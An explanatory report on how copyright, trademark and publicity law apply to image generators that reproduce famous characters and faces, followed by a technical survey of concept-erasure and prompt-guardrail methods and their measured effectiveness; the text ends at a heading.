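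It isn't clear that the order covers votes. If Midjourney tuned a model on images that users had ranked, those images might count as training data and the rankings as metadata. But a separate table of who preferred which picture is not obviously an image or video dataset. Complying with the order also satisfies Midjourney's duty to produce the datasets, so the studios might need a new request for the rankings.

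The studios suing Midjourney would have a reasonable argument for obtaining its rankings and reward models in discovery. Federal rules allow discovery of material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportionate to the needs of the case. Sterne Kessler reports that the studios accuse Midjourney of intentionally designing its model to recreate famous characters, and the rankings and reward models could help test that accusation. Courts have ordered productions on this scale before. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing books and articles, along with parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

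Midjourney could object that the rankings reveal trade secrets and users' private tastes. If Judge Kronstadt rejects the contributory claim, Midjourney could also argue that the rankings are no longer relevant, though they would still bear on willfulness. A test comparing results before and after tuning would require the models as well as the rankings, and the September order covers data but not models. Any results might stay under seal.

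### Trademark asks a different question

Nintendo also uses Mario as a brand. The main test for trademark infringement is likelihood of confusion, which means whether buyers would probably think that the trademark's owner made, sponsored or approved the goods. Courts consider factors such as the strength of the mark, the similarity of the two marks and the closeness of the products.

Someone who generates an image of Mario for their own amusement isn't selling anything, so there is no buyer to confuse. Putting him on a game's packaging is much riskier. A generator company that advertises with Mario could also mislead customers into thinking it has a license, especially since Disney once agreed to license its characters to OpenAI.

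Owners of famous marks can also sue for dilution, which doesn't require proof that consumers were confused. Dilution includes blurring, which weakens a mark's association with its owner, and tarnishment, which harms the mark's reputation. According to *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025), Judge Sidney Stein let publishers pursue dilution claims in December 2025 over famous marks in AI output that didn't contain the owners' content. The *New York Times*, the *Daily News* and Ziff Davis had given up most of these claims by August 2026, so the case is unlikely to show whether the claims would have succeeded.

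The Rogers test, from a 1989 case that Ginger Rogers brought over the film *Ginger and Fred*, gives creative works extra protection against trademark claims. Using a mark in an expressive work doesn't infringe unless the use has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about the source. In *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), a case about a dog toy shaped like a whiskey bottle, the Supreme Court held that the test doesn't apply when someone uses the mark to identify their own goods. A short film in which Mario appears as a joke might qualify for the test, but a company's use of him as its logo would not.

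Trademark law also can't replace an expired or missing copyright. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical goods, not whoever came up with the ideas in them. Nintendo therefore couldn't bring a false-origin claim merely because a generated picture doesn't disclose who invented Mario.

It is uncertain whether *Cox* will extend to trademark cases. The existing rule makes a supplier liable if it keeps serving someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a mark. Ochoa points out that this is nearly the standard the Supreme Court rejected for copyright, and he expects defendants to challenge it.

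### Generated watermarks in Britain and Ultraman in China

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025), Britain's High Court found that early versions of Stable Diffusion had infringed Getty's trademarks by producing images with Getty's watermarks. Because Stability controlled the training data, Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument that users were responsible. But she called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope," since Getty had proved only a few examples and none from newer versions.

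The models reproduced those watermarks without being asked, but raters probably didn't like them. A stray watermark spoils a picture, so tuning on raters' votes would tend to remove it and reduce the trademark problem. Raters may think a character like Mario improves a picture, so the watermark cases are weak evidence of how tuning affects such characters.

Getty lost its main remaining copyright claim against Stability AI. The judge held that Stable Diffusion isn't an "infringing copy" under UK law because the model doesn't store Getty's photographs. This view conflicts with Cooper and Grimmelmann's account of memorization. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal the holding. Getty had already dropped its claims about copied outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them.

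Chinese courts have decided two cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In one, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled in February 2024 against a company whose website generated images of him when users asked. The company had used another firm's model, so the court didn't make it remove Ultraman from the training data. The court ordered the company to block prompts that produced infringing pictures and to pay 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400.

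The second case, in Hangzhou, concerned a platform where users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train small add-on models that others could use to draw him. The courts treated the users as the direct infringers but held the platform liable for helping them, because it should have known about the infringement and hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. In December 2024, an appeals court upheld the award of 30,000 yuan. In the United States after *Cox*, a platform would not be contributorily liable for that failure alone.

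## The law on generated likenesses of real people

Copyright rarely helps someone whose face appears in a generated image, because nobody owns a copyright in their own face. If the image copies a photograph, the copyright claim usually belongs to the photographer. The person pictured must rely mainly on the right of publicity, which protects a person's identity against unauthorized commercial exploitation (Beebe, *Trademark Law*, 2016). In the United States, this right is governed by state law, so protection can vary by state.

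### What counts as a person's identity

The right can cover an imitation of a person's voice, as the Ninth Circuit's *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988) shows. After Bette Midler's manager refused to let her sing "Do You Want To Dance" in a Ford commercial, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backup singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had a license for the song and didn't use Midler's name or picture, but the court still let her sue. It limited the ruling to advertisers who deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

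Samsung advertised video recorders with a picture of a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry, standing beside the game board from *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, the show's hostess, sued. In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the robot wasn't her "likeness" under section 3344 of California's Civil Code. But it held that the state's common law protects identity more broadly, and that it doesn't matter how an advertiser evokes someone if viewers can tell who it is.

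The judges imagined an ad in which another robot, bald and dark-skinned, dunks a basketball in a red uniform with the number 23 and its tongue hanging out. Any sports fan would know the ad was about Michael Jordan. A generator could produce a figure like that for the prompt "basketball player dunking", and software that checks only for known faces would miss it.

Judge Alarcon dissented because he found no California decision extending the right beyond a person's name or likeness. Other critics objected that the ruling gives celebrities a claim over anything that reminds people of them.

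A claim under California's common law usually has four elements: the defendant used the plaintiff's identity, gained some advantage from it, had no consent, and caused an injury. Section 3344 applies only to someone who "knowingly uses" a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness, either on products or to advertise or sell something. California courts have said that a mistake is no defense to the common-law claim, so someone who uses a person's likeness by mistake can be liable under the common law but not under section 3344.

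Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law prohibit using a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. They protect ordinary people as well as celebrities.

### When free expression wins

Without limits, the right of publicity would let celebrities suppress films, jokes and criticism about them. The main limit in California comes from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001). Saderup, an artist, had drawn the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the image on prints and T-shirts. He wasn't advertising anything, but the court held that the statute also covers a likeness sold on a product. It then considered whether the First Amendment protected him.

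The court's test protects a work if the artist adds enough creative content to make it mainly the artist's own expression, with the celebrity's likeness as one of its "raw materials" rather than its "sum and substance." Even an expertly made literal portrait can violate the right of publicity. Saderup's drawing was such a portrait, and he had to pay $75,000 in damages and $150,000 in attorney fees.

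In close cases, courts can also ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. If it doesn't, the artist generally wins. Otherwise, the artist can still win by showing that the work is transformative.

The California Supreme Court applied the test to comic books in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003). The comics had villains who evoked the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, but the artists had drawn them as half human and half worm, and the publisher won. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit rejected the same defense for a college football video game that realistically depicted real players playing football. A photorealistic portrait of an actor is closer to the football game than to the comics, because it also depicts a real person realistically.

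Copyright law has built-in safeguards for speech, such as fair use and the rule that nobody owns an idea. In a law journal article on the Stooges case, Gil Peles notes that publicity law has no such system, which is why the court had to design its own test.

Preference votes could help answer the court's question about fame. If raters clearly preferred a portrait of a star to an equally attractive and well-made portrait of an invented person, that would suggest fame was adding value. High scores for celebrity portraits wouldn't show this by themselves, because raters also favor attractive faces.

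### False endorsement

A celebrity can also sue under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, if an advertisement is likely to make consumers think the celebrity endorses a product. The test is again likelihood of confusion, with the celebrity's persona in place of the trademark.

In White's case, the Ninth Circuit weighed eight factors, including how well known she was, how closely the robot resembled her, how carefully people choose a video recorder, and what Samsung intended. She had no evidence that anyone had been confused, and the figure was plainly a robot. The court still left the question of confusion to a jury, partly because Samsung had paid other celebrities to appear in the same series of ads, so readers might assume it had paid her too.

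The singer Tom Waits won a false endorsement claim in 1992 against a snack company that had hired an imitator for a radio commercial. He had never endorsed a product and believed that musicians shouldn't, according to WIPO's *Can Distinctiveness of Musical Identity be Protected under U.S. Law?*.

A false endorsement claim depends on confusion, so a prominent notice that an actor had no part in an ad might defeat it. It wouldn't necessarily defeat a publicity claim, since the company would still be using the actor's identity to attract attention.

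### Three advertisements

Suppose a soft drink company uses an image generator to make three advertisements.

In the first example, an employee asks for an image of Leonardo DiCaprio drinking the company's soda on a yacht, and the company publishes the result without his permission. This is an easy case against the company because it knowingly used an identifiable person to sell a product, and the picture adds nothing that would make it transformative. Many viewers would also assume he had agreed to it.

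The generator's developer is harder to hold liable. It earned a fee for producing the picture, and *Comedy III* shows that selling a likeness can violate the right of publicity even without an ad. But the employee chose DiCaprio, and probably nobody at the developer saw the prompt. A court would have to decide whether having his name in its logs means the developer knowingly used his likeness.

For the second ad, the employee asks for "a handsome man in his forties drinking soda on a yacht." The man in the picture looks a lot like DiCaprio, but the employee doesn't notice.

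The third ad uses the same prompt, and the man's flawless face doesn't remind viewers of anyone in particular. Nobody has a good publicity claim over him, because the company didn't use any identifiable person's identity. New York's highest court reached a similar result in 2018, in the actress Lindsay Lohan's lawsuit over a character in *Grand Theft Auto V*. The court accepted that a computer-generated figure can be a "portrait" but found that this one was a generic young woman, not recognizable as Lohan.

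Preference tuning may produce many composite faces that show no real person, if typicality bias pushes a generator toward them. Tuning could then lower the risk of right-of-publicity claims while making the faces less varied.

### Why an unrequested resemblance is hard

DiCaprio would first have to show that the man in the second ad is recognizable as him. Many people look somewhat alike, and a generated face can resemble several actors at once. In White's case, the game board made it obvious whom Samsung meant, but a yacht and a can of soda don't identify anyone. DiCaprio might need a survey in which a large share of viewers named him without prompting.

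Even a strong resemblance does not settle who used his identity, because nobody chose the resemblance in the second soda ad. In the older cases, somebody had chosen it. Ford's agency told its singer to imitate Midler, and Samsung called its picture the "Vanna White" ad. Woody Allen won a false endorsement ruling in 1985 against a video rental chain that had hired a man from a celebrity look-alike agency.

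The soda company published the picture and may have profited from it. If customers bought more soda because they thought it showed DiCaprio, the company gained an advantage from his identity, whether or not it meant to, so his common-law claim could succeed. A claim under section 3344 would probably fail at first, because the company didn't knowingly use his likeness. That would change if the company kept running the ad after his lawyers complained.

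The transformative-use test doesn't fit an accidental likeness well. The company didn't know the face was DiCaprio's, so it wasn't using it as raw material for a comment about him. But it could argue that the ad's value didn't come from his fame. This argument would be more convincing if the ad had done no better than one with an unknown face.

The developer's position is different because it chose the training data and the reward. DiCaprio might argue that his face appeared because the developer trained the generator on his photographs and then rewarded the kind of face that raters like. In *Midler*, the court inferred that Bette Midler's voice was valuable from the trouble the agency took to imitate it. A developer that tunes its generator on millions of general votes has not made a similar effort to imitate any particular actor.

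As with copyrighted characters, the argument against the developer would be stronger if its employees had knowingly kept a bias toward famous faces. Even then, they would have chosen to produce famous faces in general, and a court might still ask whether that counts as using a particular person's face. No court appears to have decided this question.

Such cases may be uncommon, because generators in the Sony AI test rarely produced a recognizable celebrity when the prompt left out the name.

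An unknown person may sometimes have better evidence than a celebrity. Suppose a New York business ran an ad using the real person's face that Yarkoni and colleagues obtained with their T-shirt prompt. That person could argue that the face matched theirs exactly and not by coincidence. Their lack of fame wouldn't bar the claim, but it would make false endorsement hard to prove because few customers would recognize them.

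### Rulings on AI voices and faces

The most detailed ruling on an AI likeness so far concerns voices. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, decided in July 2025, two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued a company that sells text-to-speech software. They said people working for Lovo had hired them through the freelance marketplace Fiverr without identifying themselves. One told Lehrman that his recordings were for "research purposes only," and another told Sage that hers were test scripts for internal use. Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage $400.

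They later heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. Lovo was selling subscribers clones of both voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman." Kyle Snow was the software's default voice, according to the complaint.

Judge Paul Oetken dismissed most of the federal trademark and copyright claims. He let the actors continue with their claims under sections 50 and 51, under consumer protection law, and for breach of contract. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, calls the opinion a useful map of the possible claims. Like the MiniMax decision, the opinion was only a ruling on a motion to dismiss.

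The copyright claim over the clones failed because they were new recordings. As Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains, copyright in a recording covers direct copying and doesn't stop anyone from imitating the voice on it. The publicity claim didn't have that problem because the statute protects the person's voice, not a recording of it.

Reproducing a person's likeness is also different from copying a photograph of them. A search for copied photographs would find no match for the likeness of Barack Obama that Nasr and colleagues got from Stable Diffusion, but an advertiser who used it without permission could still violate Obama's right of publicity. A likeness claim can therefore succeed even if the generator hasn't memorized any one photograph, and a developer who removed every near-copy from a generator's output could still face publicity claims.

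Independent creation is a defense to copyright infringement but not to a publicity claim, which doesn't require copying. If a face resembles a star by chance, the defendant has to argue that the face isn't identifiable as the star or that nobody used the star's identity.

The ruling shows that a toolmaker like Lovo can face a publicity claim over what its own software produces. But Lovo had selected these two actors, made a separate clone of each, and used the clones in its advertising. The actors also stressed that each clone copied one voice rather than a composite of many. None of this applies when a general image generator happens to produce a celebrity's likeness.

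An earlier ruling on faces has the same limitation. In 2023 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim by Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, against the maker of Reface, an app that let users put their own faces onto pictures and clips of celebrities. The company argued that swapping the face made the result transformative, but the judge wouldn't accept that at such an early stage of the case. Young was in the app's catalog, so neither the company nor its users had come across his likeness by accident.

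### Newer laws on digital replicas

Lawmakers have started to write rules specifically for generated voices and faces. These rules generally make whoever publishes a replica liable, and some also apply to companies that supply tools for making replicas of particular people.

| Law | Status | Who can be liable |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 50-f | In force since May 2021 | Whoever uses a dead performer's replica without the heirs' consent |
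| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 1, 2024 | Whoever knowingly publishes an unauthorized voice or likeness, and suppliers of tools made mainly to produce them |
| New York's synthetic performer law | In force since June 9, 2026 | Advertisers who knowingly use a synthetic performer without saying so |
| NO FAKES Act (federal) | Bill, not yet law | Whoever knowingly publishes an unauthorized replica, and suppliers of tools aimed at specific people |
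| Denmark's copyright amendment | Proposed in 2025, with a planned start of March 31, 2026 | Whoever shares a realistic imitation with the public without consent |

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act protects voices whether a recording contains the real voice or a simulation. Whether it covers a tool depends on the tool's primary purpose or function. An app made to clone singers could be covered, but a general image generator probably wouldn't be, even if it sometimes drew a celebrity.

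New York first regulated the use of dead performers' likenesses, and in December 2025 it strengthened the requirement to get their heirs' consent. The synthetic performer law, from the same month, applies to generated performers who look human but aren't recognizable as any real performer. The man in the third soda ad would count as a synthetic performer. The company could use him without paying anyone, but it would have to disclose that he was synthetic or risk a penalty of $1,000, rising to $5,000 for later violations.

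Denmark's proposal would protect everyone's face and voice until 50 years after their death, with exceptions for satire and parody. The protection would be part of the country's copyright act, but no one would have to show that an imitation copied a particular photograph or recording.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would create a national right over digital replicas. The bill defines a replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person. People could license the right during their lives but not sell it, and their heirs could keep it for 10 years after death, with renewals up to a limit of 70 years. The bill exempts uses such as news, documentaries, parody and fleeting appearances, unless the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct.

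The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on June 18, 2026 (Donaldson, 2026). On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt by Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, to pass it in the full Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Senator Blackburn's office says in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* that the bill would override future state laws on digital replicas. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) notes that people can still rely on the existing patchwork of state laws until Congress passes a law.

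If the bill became law, the soda company would clearly be liable for the first ad. It probably wouldn't be liable for the second, because it would be liable only if it knew the picture was an unauthorized replica or deliberately avoided finding out. Even after learning of the resemblance, it would be safe if it took the ad down as soon as feasible. The third ad wouldn't contain a replica of anyone.

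The U.S. Senate text gives general-purpose developers even more protection. A developer would be liable for supplying a generator only if it designed the generator mainly to make unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people, if the generator had little other commercial use, or if the developer promoted it for that purpose. Tuning on ordinary preference votes doesn't target any specific person, so it wouldn't by itself bring a general image generator under the bill, even if it made famous faces much more common. The protection covers only claims under the bill, so DiCaprio could still argue under California's common law that the developer had used his identity.

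## Removing or blocking characters and faces

A developer that wants its image generator to stop drawing Mario can change the model's weights, which is called concept erasure, or add guardrails that act on the prompt or the generated image. Most methods of both kinds start from the character's name, so they are better suited to prompts that ask for Mario than to prompts that only mention a plumber but still produce him.

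### Turning a name against its character

At each denoising step, a diffusion generator predicts which part of the current picture is noise. It usually makes this prediction twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the difference between the two is the prompt's influence on the picture.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an early erasure method, reverses that influence. Let $\epsilon_0(z,t,c)$ be the original model's noise prediction for a noisy picture $z$ at step $t$ with prompt $c$, and let $\varnothing$ be the empty prompt. ESD trains a copy of the model so that its prediction for $c$ matches the target

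$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_0(z,t,\varnothing) - \lambda\big[\epsilon_0(z,t,c) - \epsilon_0(z,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train with a target of this form in *Erased but Recoverable*. If $c$ is "Mario," the bracketed term is the influence of his name, and λ sets how strongly to reverse it. With λ at 0, the name would have no more effect than an empty prompt, and with λ at 1, it pushes the picture away from Mario as strongly as it used to push toward him. Generators multiply a prompt's influence by a guidance scale, often 7.5, so with λ at 1, a name that used to add 7.5 times the Mario direction now subtracts the same amount.

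Noise predictions also encode which pictures are likely, so we can restate the target in terms of probability. For the prompt "Mario," the erased model's distribution over pictures $x$ is roughly

$$p(x \mid c) \propto \frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(c \mid x)^{\lambda}}$$

where $p_0(c \mid x)$ is how strongly the original model associates picture $x$ with the name. Pictures that plainly show Mario become unlikely. This is the same kind of reweighting that preference tuning performs, except that the "reward" is for not looking like Mario.

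How broadly this works depends on which weights the training changes. According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the words of a prompt influence the picture, while ESD-u changes the other layers and suppresses the concept more broadly. The paper lists three standards for erasure: the model shouldn't generate the target, synonyms shouldn't bring it back, and the model should still be able to generate unrelated concepts. The standard on synonyms matters most for characters the user didn't ask for, because if training changes only the model's response to the word "Mario," a prompt for a "video-game plumber" may still produce him.

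### Giving the name something else to draw

ESD specifies what the model should avoid but not what it should draw instead. Concept ablation supplies a replacement, called an anchor, such as "plumber" for Mario. *CoreUnlearn* (2026) gives a general objective for methods of this kind. In simplified notation, training minimizes

$$\|f(c_{\text{Mario}}) - f_0(c_{\text{plumber}})\| + \sum_n \|f(c_n) - f_0(c_n)\|$$

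where $f_0$ is the original model's prediction and $f$ is the edited model's. The first term makes "Mario" produce what "plumber" used to produce. The sum keeps the predictions for other concepts where they were, but it covers only the concepts that the developer chose to list.

Good anchors for characters are hard to find. SpongeBob has no obvious generic version to use as a replacement, the way "cat" can replace "grumpy cat." An anchor can also fail because it already produces the character. Most generators in the 50-character study drew Mario when asked for a video-game plumber, so a developer who chose that phrase as the anchor would be training the model to keep drawing Mario.

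### Mario and Luigi in a closed-form edit

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training loop. Cross-attention layers multiply each word's embedding by a matrix $W_0$. UCE calculates a new matrix $W$ directly. In simplified form, it minimizes

$$\sum_{i}\|W c_i - W_0 a_i\|^2 + \sum_{j}\|W c_j - W_0 c_j\|^2$$

where each $c_i$ is a name to erase, $a_i$ is its anchor, and each $c_j$ is a concept to protect. Setting the derivative to zero gives

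$$W = \Big(\sum_i W_0 a_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_j W_0 c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_j c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

provided that the last matrix has an inverse.

Now suppose we erase only Mario. Let $m$ be his embedding and $a$ the plumber's, and let every embedding have length 1. The output for "Mario" has to change by $\delta = W_0 a - W_0 m$. The smallest edit that does this adds $\delta m^{\top}$ to $W_0$, giving $W = W_0 + \delta m^{\top}$. Multiplying $W$ by $m$ then gives $W_0 m + \delta = W_0 a$, which is the plumber's output.

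The same edit also changes the model's output for Luigi. If his embedding $l$ has a similarity of 0.8 with Mario's embedding $m$, that output moves by $\delta(m^{\top}l) = 0.8\,\delta$, or 80% of the change meant for Mario. The model may lose much of what made Luigi distinctive, even though the edit was meant to remove only Mario.

The developer can add Luigi to the protected list, but then the edit has to use only the part of Mario's embedding that Luigi doesn't share. Suppose that Wario, another character from the same games, has a similarity of 0.6 with Mario and 0.3 with Luigi. In the first edit, Wario's output moves by $0.6\,\delta$. With Luigi protected, it moves by

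$$\frac{0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.3}{1 - 0.8^2}\,\delta = \delta$$

So protecting Luigi raises the damage to Wario from 60% to 100%. These similarities are invented, but in general a protected list helps the characters on it and can hurt similar characters that are not on it.

An edit can also handle only a limited number of names. Embeddings in Stable Diffusion v1.4 have 768 numbers, so a matrix can meet at most 768 independent requirements exactly. Erasing 200 characters would leave room to protect at most 568 other concepts, and in practice fewer, because many names take up several tokens and their embeddings change with the surrounding words.

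### How much of a character disappears

*Erase but Preserve* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested erasure on 80 animated characters that Stable Diffusion v1.4 can reliably draw, generating 100 images of each with prompts from GPT-4o. LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, identified the character in 66.9% of images from the unedited generator.

They then applied four methods that change the weights: UCE, ESD-u, concept ablation and MACE. Each method used either a general anchor (empty text or "toy") or a substitute that the researchers had optimized for the character. The last two columns give a score for visual appeal, which was 5.30 for the unedited model.

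| Method | Characters identified, general anchor | Characters identified, optimized anchor | Appeal, general anchor | Appeal, optimized anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | 6.0% | 3.2% | 4.74 | 5.01 |
| MACE | 9.0% | 17.5% | 4.76 | 4.76 |
| UCE | 9.6% | 7.2% | 4.74 | 4.94 |
| ESD-u | 36.0% | 13.6% | 4.83 | 4.99 |

With a general anchor, ESD-u left more than half of the original identifications in place, while the other three methods removed about 85% or more of them. A better anchor helped every method except MACE.

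The true rates are probably somewhat higher. The researchers chose characters that the generator draws reliably, yet LLaVA identified only two-thirds of the unedited images, so it may miss many characters that a person would recognize. If it also misses a third of the remaining characters, a measured rate of 6% means a true rate of about 9%. LLaVA might also be less likely than a human fan to recognize a distorted Mario.

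Li, Fu and colleagues tested the effect on unrelated images with captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. This doesn't measure the effect on related characters. A generator could still draw kitchens and giraffes well after an edit to remove Mario had damaged its ability to draw Luigi.

### Dozens of names at once

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Hoag and colleagues cite, is a benchmark of prompts for unsafe or legally risky images. It includes a collection of 203 cartoon characters (143 from Disney and 60 from Pokémon) and 200 company logos. The researchers tested erasing the characters and political figures from Stable Diffusion v1.4, but did not test erasing the logos.

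Each method had 50 keywords to remove. Each prompt was used to make two images and counted as producing the character if either image showed it. The last column measures how well images match ordinary prompts, where higher is better.

| Method | Prompts that produced the character | Match with ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 30.97 |
| SPEED | 85.4% | 30.52 |
| UCE | 54.5% | 27.36 |
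| MACE | 28.1% | 23.91 |
| TRCE | 15.7% | 30.40 |

TRCE, which changes how the model handles both text and images, performed best and did little harm to output on ordinary prompts. MACE removed many characters but badly damaged the model's other output. SPEED left the model intact but removed no characters, and RECE made the model unusable.

*Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) describes SPEED and MACE as able to remove hundreds of concepts at once. The results above give reason to doubt this for characters, since neither method worked well on a list of 50.

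UCE also looks much worse here than in the test by Li, Fu and colleagues, where LLaVA identified 9.6% of characters. Part of the gap arises because a prompt counts if either of its two images succeeds. If the images are independent, 54.5% of prompts corresponds to about 33% of images. The rest could come from removing many names in one edit, or from differences in the prompts and detectors.

It is also unclear whether the test covered only the 50 listed characters or all 203. If it covered all of them, TRCE must have suppressed many characters that it wasn't set to remove. That would help a developer who wants to block a whole franchise, but it would be a problem for one who wants to keep some of its characters, such as Luigi.

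Politicians were easier to remove than characters. SPEED cut the share of prompts that produced them from 91.4% to 20.1%, with no loss on ordinary prompts, and UCE cut it to 23.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty with characters to their visual variety. The prompts may be another reason. The researchers had GPT-4o write the character prompts from pictures, asking for the name and giving a description of hair, goggles and cape as an example. An edit that removes only the name would leave such a description intact, and that may be enough to produce the character.

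The same weakness affects real people who aren't famous. Yarkoni and colleagues got a real person's face from a prompt for a blue T-shirt. That person's name probably never appeared in the captions, so there would be no name to erase. Removing the repeated photographs from the training data would solve the problem more directly.

There is less evidence on logos. *Obliviate* (2026) extends erasure to generators that build an image piece by piece and uses Coca-Cola branding as one of its test cases.

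Researchers have recovered erased concepts from edited models, so a low rate in a test doesn't prove that the character has left the weights.

### Rewriting the prompt and subtracting the name

Companies disclose little about their guardrails. Hoag and colleagues note that Google's guidelines describe protections for celebrities at both the prompt and the image stage. OpenAI's documentation for DALL-E 3 lists five safety measures but mentions intellectual property only under prompt rewriting. Outsiders also can't tell how much effect a guardrail has, because they can't switch it off and compare the results.

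Researchers can make that comparison on open models. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, the 50-character study, imitated DALL-E's prompt rewriting by giving GPT-4 the instructions that DALL-E appears to use. It combined this rewriting with negative prompts, which tell the generator what to avoid. The table shows how many of the 50 characters appeared in images from Playground v2.5.

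| Negative prompt | User's prompt is the name | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten related keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting prompts alone cut the number by half. One rewritten prompt left out Mario's name but kept nearly everything else about him, describing a middle-aged Italian man with a bushy mustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Rewrites that failed contained an average of 0.67 of the five words that most often appear with the character's name in image captions, compared with 0.39 in those that worked.

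The phrase "copyrighted character" did nothing useful as a negative prompt, probably because copyright isn't something a picture shows. The character's name worked far better, but mainly when the prompt no longer contained it. The arithmetic of guidance suggests why. With a scale of 7.5, the generator uses

$$7.5\,\epsilon(\text{prompt}) - 6.5\,\epsilon(\text{negative prompt})$$

If both prompts are "Mario," this reduces to $\epsilon(\text{Mario})$, so the negative prompt cancels the amplification but the model is still conditioned on "Mario." Once rewriting removes his name from the main prompt, using "Mario" as the negative prompt pushes the picture away from him, much as ESD does permanently.

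The full combination also worked on other generators. It cut the number of characters from 33.0 to 1.7 for Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 28.3 to 11.3 for the video generator VideoFusion. For Playground, the match with the general request rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.81.

The researchers assumed in these tests that the service already knew which character to exclude. The service can easily identify the character when the user types its name. When the prompt was a long description, adding the right name to the negative prompt still cut the number of characters by more than half. But for a prompt like "video-game plumber," the service would have to recognize that the generator was likely to draw Mario, and do the same for every other innocent phrase that leads to a famous character.

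Wang and colleagues avoid part of that problem by checking the output. Their system detects generated content that may infringe, then uses guidance to steer the generation away from the character, without retraining the model. It can therefore remove Mario even when the prompt didn't ask for him, but its success depends on the detector. For example, if a generator draws Mario for 30% of plumber prompts, the detector catches 86% of those images, and redrawing always removes him, Mario would still appear for about 4% of prompts. If the detector also wrongly flags 10% of the other images, the system would redraw images unnecessarily for 7% of prompts.

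### Asking the generator not to infringe

A simpler approach is to ask the model for originality. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, added such instructions to prompts for the same 50 characters. They work at Munich Re, a reinsurer with an interest in how much legal risk a client can remove. One instruction asked for an original creation, "legally distinct from copyrighted material," with inventive shapes, different colors and fantastical clothing.

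People who knew the characters judged the results. With Stable Diffusion 2, the instruction cut what the researchers call the infringement rate by 85%, even though the prompt still named the character. With the newer Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt, it cut the rate by only 8% to 10%. The researchers suspect that larger models have memorized more. Stable Diffusion 3 may also be better at drawing whatever a prompt names, so extra words no longer stop it from drawing Mario.

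The useful part of the instruction was probably the request for different clothes and colors, since these generators don't understand copyright law. That would explain why it changed Spider-Man, whose costume identifies him, but failed with Pikachu, who stayed recognizable in new clothing. Sarna and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the generator, step by step, to imagine something new and then check that it was legally distinct. On Stable Diffusion 2, the instruction about shapes and clothes gave a rate 75% lower than that prompt did.

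Combining the instruction with rewriting and negative prompts cut the rate by up to 98%. The rate averages one judgment per character, so a single image changes it by two percentage points.

### Learned substitutes

The optimized anchors that Li, Fu and colleagues tested as replacements in other methods also work without changing the weights. An anchor for Mario is meant to be a stand-in with roughly his build and pose but none of his distinctive details. To make one, the researchers invent a new word and adjust its embedding. Early in denoising, when the generator settles the layout, the new word should lead to the same outline as "Mario." Later, when the generator adds detail, the word should reconstruct a reference picture of him as poorly as possible.

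When a prompt contains a listed name, the system swaps in the new embedding once the layout has stabilized, which in one example happened a little over a quarter of the way through generation. In the main test, the share of images in which LLaVA identified the character fell from 66.9% to 6.0%, while visual appeal fell only from 5.30 to 5.18. Swapping from the start cut identification further, to 3.0%, but changed the rest of the picture much more.

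This is the best result so far for users who want their scene kept. But the method only affects prompts that contain a listed name, so it doesn't remove a Mario the user didn't ask for. Using the learned word as an anchor in a weight edit instead might affect more prompts, but the researchers report results for named characters and not for generic prompts.

### What lawful users lose

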